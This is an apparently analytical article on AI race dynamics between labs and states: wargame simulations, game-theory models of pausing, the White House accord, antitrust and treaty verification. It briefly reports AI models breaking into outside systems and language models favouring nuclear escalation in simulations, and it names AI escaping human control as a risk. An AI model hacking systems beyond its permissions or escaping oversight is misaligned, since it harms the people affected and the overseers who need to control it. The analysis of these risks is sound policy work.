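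Real leaders have advisers, allies and voters, and they would die in the war they started. Models have none of these reasons for caution and may treat the exercise as fiction. Payne also suggests that they may lack the fear that kept Kennedy and Khrushchev careful in 1962. But nobody has seen how leaders act after nuclear weapons are used in a crisis between great powers, so the human record is also a limited guide. The simulations are better evidence about the advice models might give than about nuclear launches, since a model that favours escalation could influence a tired official long before anyone lets it control a weapon.

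Games with human players give a more mixed picture. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years of AI development. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on 43 of these games, held over four years. It found that races were destabilising, that theft of AI systems mattered a great deal, and that good outcomes depended on cooperation. Players often reached international agreements, though many of these came under strain. This suggests that people do not simply race to the end when they can talk to each other. But the findings are the impressions of the people who ran the games, not measurements, and the designers' views of AI shaped the rules.

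### How smaller wars spread military AI

Military AI also develops in wars between weaker powers, which can draw in great powers. Kempkey and colleagues point out that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, and that six outside states are involved in Sudan's war. They model the risk of a great-power war as the rate of smaller wars multiplied by three probabilities: that great powers join on opposite sides, that this creates pressure to escalate, and that attempts to calm it fail.

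They do not put numbers in this formula, but an example shows how much the diplomats' success rate matters. Suppose there are 60 smaller wars a year, great powers take opposite sides in 10% of them, 5% of those come close to escalating, and diplomats defuse 90% of these. The risk of a great-power war is then 3% a year. If faster weapons cut the diplomats' success rate to 80%, the risk doubles to 6%.

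During the Cold War, no proxy war grew into a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful management, helped by direct communication, shared limits on nuclear use and having hours to decide. The superpowers could also deny responsibility for what their local allies did. Autonomous weapons could shorten the time for decisions and make denial harder, so the Cold War record is only modestly reassuring.

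Smaller wars also let armies test AI in combat and pass on what they learn. The best figures so far are for ordinary drones, which Mexican cartels used in 5 attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly them, but the attacks had increased before those reports appeared. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that human skill, not AI, has spread in this way. They also judge only the direction of each effect, so their work supports the claim that smaller wars speed up military competition but doesn't show by how much.

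Open-weight models could speed up the next stage. A pilot has to travel and train, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can send it across a border in minutes. An armed group would still need equipment and experience to use the model well, and a battlefield is one of the few places to get both.

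## What it takes for rivals to stop together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be "better for the world", but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If both meant it, their companies are in a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by doing what the other does. They could still race, because neither can easily tell whether the other has stopped or ever would.

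### How far a race goes

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two companies developing a dangerous technology. Each company's technology improves steadily until the company permanently stops developing it. Better technology raises a company's own profits and lowers its rival's. While either company is still developing, each month carries some chance, called the hazard, of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the hazard is gone, and each keeps earning from the technology it has built.

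A company deciding whether to continue for another month compares the percentage by which the month would raise all its future profits with the chance that the month would destroy them. If its rival stood still, the company should continue as long as the gain is larger than the risk. A month that adds 3% to future profits is worth a 2% risk of disaster but not a 4% risk. The company's patience makes no difference, because both percentages apply to the same future profits.

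For example, suppose two companies divide a market of fixed size. If they have spent x and y months on development, the first company's share is

e^(0.1x) / (e^(0.1x) + e^(0.1y)).

The 0.1 is the sensitivity of market shares to a lead. A company with share s can raise its profits by 0.1 × (1 − s) in a month, so companies with larger shares have less to gain. Suppose also that the monthly hazard is 0.001 times the number of months elapsed, which makes it 1% after ten months and 5% after fifty.

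When the companies are level, each can gain 5% a month, so the hazard equals the gain after 50 months. A company whose rival made no progress would stop much sooner, after about 16 months. It would then have 84% of the market, and its monthly gain and the hazard would both be about 1.6%.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race ends somewhere between these two limits if each company immediately sees when the other stops and both know that both are rational. Neither continues past 50 months, because a company that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too. The race also can't end before about 16 months, because the last company still developing faces a rival at least as advanced as one that never started, and so has at least as much of the market left to win.

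The table shows three possible outcomes for very patient companies. A company's expected share is its market share multiplied by the chance of no disaster.

| | Chance of disaster | Expected shares |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop at the start | 0% | 50%, 50% |
| One stops after 24 months, the other after 32 | 39% | 19%, 41% |
| Both stop after 50 months | 71% | 14%, 14% |

Both companies would be best off stopping at the start, since the market never grows. But stopping then is not an equilibrium, because the hazard is still close to zero and one more month would bring a company about 5% more profit. The middle row is an equilibrium. The company that stops after 24 months knows its rival will go on to month 32, and it would do worse by racing to the upper limit. It still gets less than half as much as its rival, so each company would like the other to stop first.

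### When a company can't see its rival stop

When one company stops, its rival may not learn of it until some time later. Meanwhile, the company that stopped loses customers, and the hazard continues because the rival is still advancing. The race becomes a war of attrition, in which both sides want the contest to end but each wants the other to give in first.

If each company takes long enough to learn that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If this delay is short enough, both always stop eventually. They may go past the upper limit, but the average overshoot shrinks roughly in line with the delay. Outlasting a rival brings only the extra profit earned during the delay, while every month of racing together hurts both companies.

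Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an example in which the risk of disaster stays constant during a race. If their unit of time is a year, a race has a 63% chance of ending in disaster in its first year. A company values a joint stop at ten times its current yearly profit, and endless racing at only about 1.2 times that profit. Because stopping is worth so much more, even an average delay of just under 15 years is short enough to prevent endless racing. But this assumes each company is certain the other would stop once it got the news.

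### When a company doubts that its rival would stop

A company may instead suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Against such a rival, David Tan's argument that the loss from a disaster cancels out of the decision has most force. What a company should do then depends on how likely it thinks it is that the rival is rational. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, there are three regions of trust:

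| Each company's confidence that the other is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster strikes |
| 9% to 17% | Rational companies may stop at once, or may race forever |
| Above 17% | Rational companies can stop at once, and endless racing becomes less likely as confidence grows |

If two rational companies are each 50% confident in the other, the chance that they race forever is at most 4.4%. These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in this example. If the hazard rate were 40% lower, the companies would always race unless each was at least 38% confident in the other.

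Faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better. If each company thinks there is about a one-in-twelve chance that the other is rational, the result depends on the delay as follows:

| Average delay in noticing that a rival has stopped | What happens |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Rational companies may stop together, or may race forever |
| Between 7 months and 2.3 years | Both always race forever |
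| Less than 7 months | One company can afford to stop first, and a rational rival follows |

When it takes a long time to detect whether a rival has stopped, a company that agreed to stop on a certain day has little reason to keep going just to check, since it could spend years in danger before it found out. Faster detection shortens that time, so each company waits for proof that the other has stopped, and neither stops. When detection is faster still, a company loses little by stopping first, because a rational rival soon notices and stops too.

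This is a poor argument against monitoring, because the reversal in the example happens only when confidence is between about 7% and 12%. For companies that trust each other more than that, racing is never certain. But the example suggests that moderately good monitoring may achieve little between rivals who deeply distrust each other.

### Pausing and restarting

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that stopping is final, which is a strong one because a company that pauses a training run can usually restart it. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the paper after Amodei called in September for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort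 to develop the tools for pacing.

In the second model, safety improves at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster only while the leading company's technology is ahead of safety. Under a pacing strategy, companies that are tied advance no faster than safety does. If one is ahead, it pauses at a chosen distance beyond the safe level, and the other races to catch up.

Companies that both race from the safe level are better off pacing if the hazard is greater than

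(1 − g) × (α − β),

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If joint racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half the companies' top speed, the threshold is a hazard of 10% a year.

Companies may race even if they prefer to pace. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. Patience and faster safety progress both favour pacing, but even very fast safety progress does not always eliminate the racing equilibrium.

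Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can develop a model internally for months before anyone sees it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold back their strongest models, so monitoring only releases would leave a lot of room to cheat.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control and audit:

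- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

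The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, and it does not require them to publish the audit results. Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

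Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain just as much from speeding up. Audits could make safety work more effective, but the companies in his model cancel part of the benefit by going faster, as they also do when they are required to do more safety work. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept to the same speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they use to make AI more capable from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%.

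The accord's supporters make a different case. Zuckerberg spoke of building public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Huang said that safety is how companies earn trust. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves some questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

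Audits could prevent some failures that have little to do with speed. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor who reports to an independent board committee would make such warnings harder to ignore. The companies have begun to act on the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

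The regular meetings could also give the companies more reason to trust each other, which can matter even if no payoff changes. Gan's model can't show this effect because each company chooses its research share once and never reacts to the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies can hold back because they expect their rivals to respond in kind. The models therefore disagree less about the accord than they seem to. Gan is right that the accord leaves the reward for speed in place. Whether it could still help the companies coordinate depends on how much they learn about each other, and its text provides for little of that.

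### One company's restraint

A company that slows down alone gives up a lot and achieves much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies in Gan's model cuts its capability research to the common rule's 0.06% of computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction they would achieve if all three followed the rule.

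Under Gan's formulas, if one company holds back, its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from a third to about 1%. Even counting the lower risk, its expected value falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. Rivals may slow down in response, but when the prize is small relative to what every surviving company keeps, a little restraint by one company makes the others speed up.

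A voluntary pledge by all three would be hard to keep for the same reason. If one company secretly went back to 50% while the others kept to 0.06%, its expected value would rise by about 40%, even though the risk of catastrophe would rise from 6% to about 40%. For the pledge to hold, a penalty or a quick response from rivals would have to cancel that gain.

### Publishing everything

Open source, in an ideal form, would reduce the companies' total research to the same level as a common rule would, without anyone setting a limit. Gan imagines that every company immediately publishes each finding about how to make AI more capable. No company can then get ahead, so speed no longer improves its odds of winning the prize. Each company's research also moves everybody forward, so the company has to weigh the whole danger against the whole saving in time.

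Real releases fall short of this. If a company published its findings six months late, the head start would multiply its odds against a rival by about 1.6. Companies would be tempted to keep their best findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. Gan's model also considers only the danger of AI escaping human control. It leaves out misuse, such as a criminal adapting a published method to build a better hacking tool, and misuse is probably the strongest reason not to publish everything.

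### Changing the payoffs

Other remedies change different parts of a company's calculation.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | What a company loses by causing harm | The company may be unable to pay |
| Sharing the prize | What a company gains by being ahead | Power and prestige are hard to share |
| Consolidation | How many rivals a company can take business from | Fewer companies can charge more and hold more power |
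| Binding rules on speed | What a company gains by breaking ranks | Someone has to measure research and punish cheating |
| Verification | What each side expects the other to do | Some research is easy to hide |

Liability after the fact does little in the 50-month race, because a company there already loses everything in a disaster. Charging companies in advance would work better. A monthly fee equal to the hazard multiplied by the company's own value would double what each month of development costs it. Two level companies would then stop after 25 months instead of 50, and the chance of disaster by the upper limit would fall from 71% to 27%. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect, but only if insurers could estimate the risk, and they lack good data because no such disaster has happened.

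Companies could share the prize by owning part of each other. If two level companies each held a quarter of the other's shares, a company that took a customer from its rival would lose some of the benefit through its stake in that rival. Their upper limit would also fall to 25 months. If each held half, neither would have any commercial reason to race. A flat tax on profits would not do the same, because it would reduce the profits a company puts at risk by as much as those it hopes to win.

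Gan's model gives a similar result. If the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. OpenAI promised something like this in its 2018 charter, which said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first and start assisting it. But a company can always decide that its rival isn't careful enough to qualify.

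A merger of the two companies in the fixed market would end their race at once, and in Gan's model, the risk is also lower with two companies than with three. But customers would lose the benefits of competition, and one group of executives would control a very powerful technology. If the main rival is abroad, a merger at home may not end the race.

Binding rules can limit the speed of development directly. A government could cap the share of computing power that a company spends on capability research, or require a safety review before the next large training run. A cap would leave more computing power for serving customers with existing models, though those customers would wait longer for better ones. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. That risk is greatest if the limits apply to newcomers far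 behind the frontier.

### Antitrust law

An agreement between rivals to slow down can look like a cartel. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

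Antitrust authorities have reason to be suspicious of companies that agree not to outdo each other. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. They had presented their cooperation as a way to solve the pollution problem faster, so a claim to be acting in the public interest is not enough to show that an agreement is harmless. AI companies could also use safety meetings to agree to delay an expensive safeguard.

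Antitrust law allows some cooperation between competitors. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which courts weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against their harm to competition. He distinguishes standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. The regular meetings under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns even though the accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

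Companies that watch each other and slow down independently, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, face less legal risk, because similar behaviour without an agreement generally does not break US antitrust law. The subscribers' case depends partly on whether public statements can count as an agreement. A law that set the pace for every company would avoid much of the problem, since a company that obeys it is not conspiring with its rivals. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make safety talks less risky, but it would not make a promise to slow down enforceable.

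### Limits between states

A domestic rule does not settle what foreign rivals will do. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

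Like the White House accord, the compact as Burnham's office describes it sets no limit on speed. It could still help by letting governments see more of what companies in other countries are doing. How much it helps will depend on whether the independent checks cover unreleased models and whether governments that distrust each other accept the results. Trump's opposition to global AI rules makes a strict version unlikely for now.

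A treaty that limited the speed of AI development would need a way to catch cheating in time. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding a secret training project each month, they would find 72% of such projects within a year. At 20% a month, they would find 93%. How quickly they would need to find a project depends on how long a cheater needs to gain a useful lead, which nobody knows.

Inspectors could track data centres and shipments of advanced chips, but they would find it hard to detect better algorithms. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a treaty would have to halve its computing limit every year to keep preventing the development of models with that ability. After five years the limit would be about 3% of the original, and inspectors would have to monitor many more computers, including some used for ordinary work. Inspections could also expose trade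 or military secrets, and a strict limit would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI.

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, because each could detect such tests from a distance. They left out underground tests after failing to agree on inspections. The treaty ended most of the fallout from testing, but both superpowers went on testing underground for decades. A limit on the largest AI training runs could similarly slow the most visible part of the race while research that is easier to hide continued.
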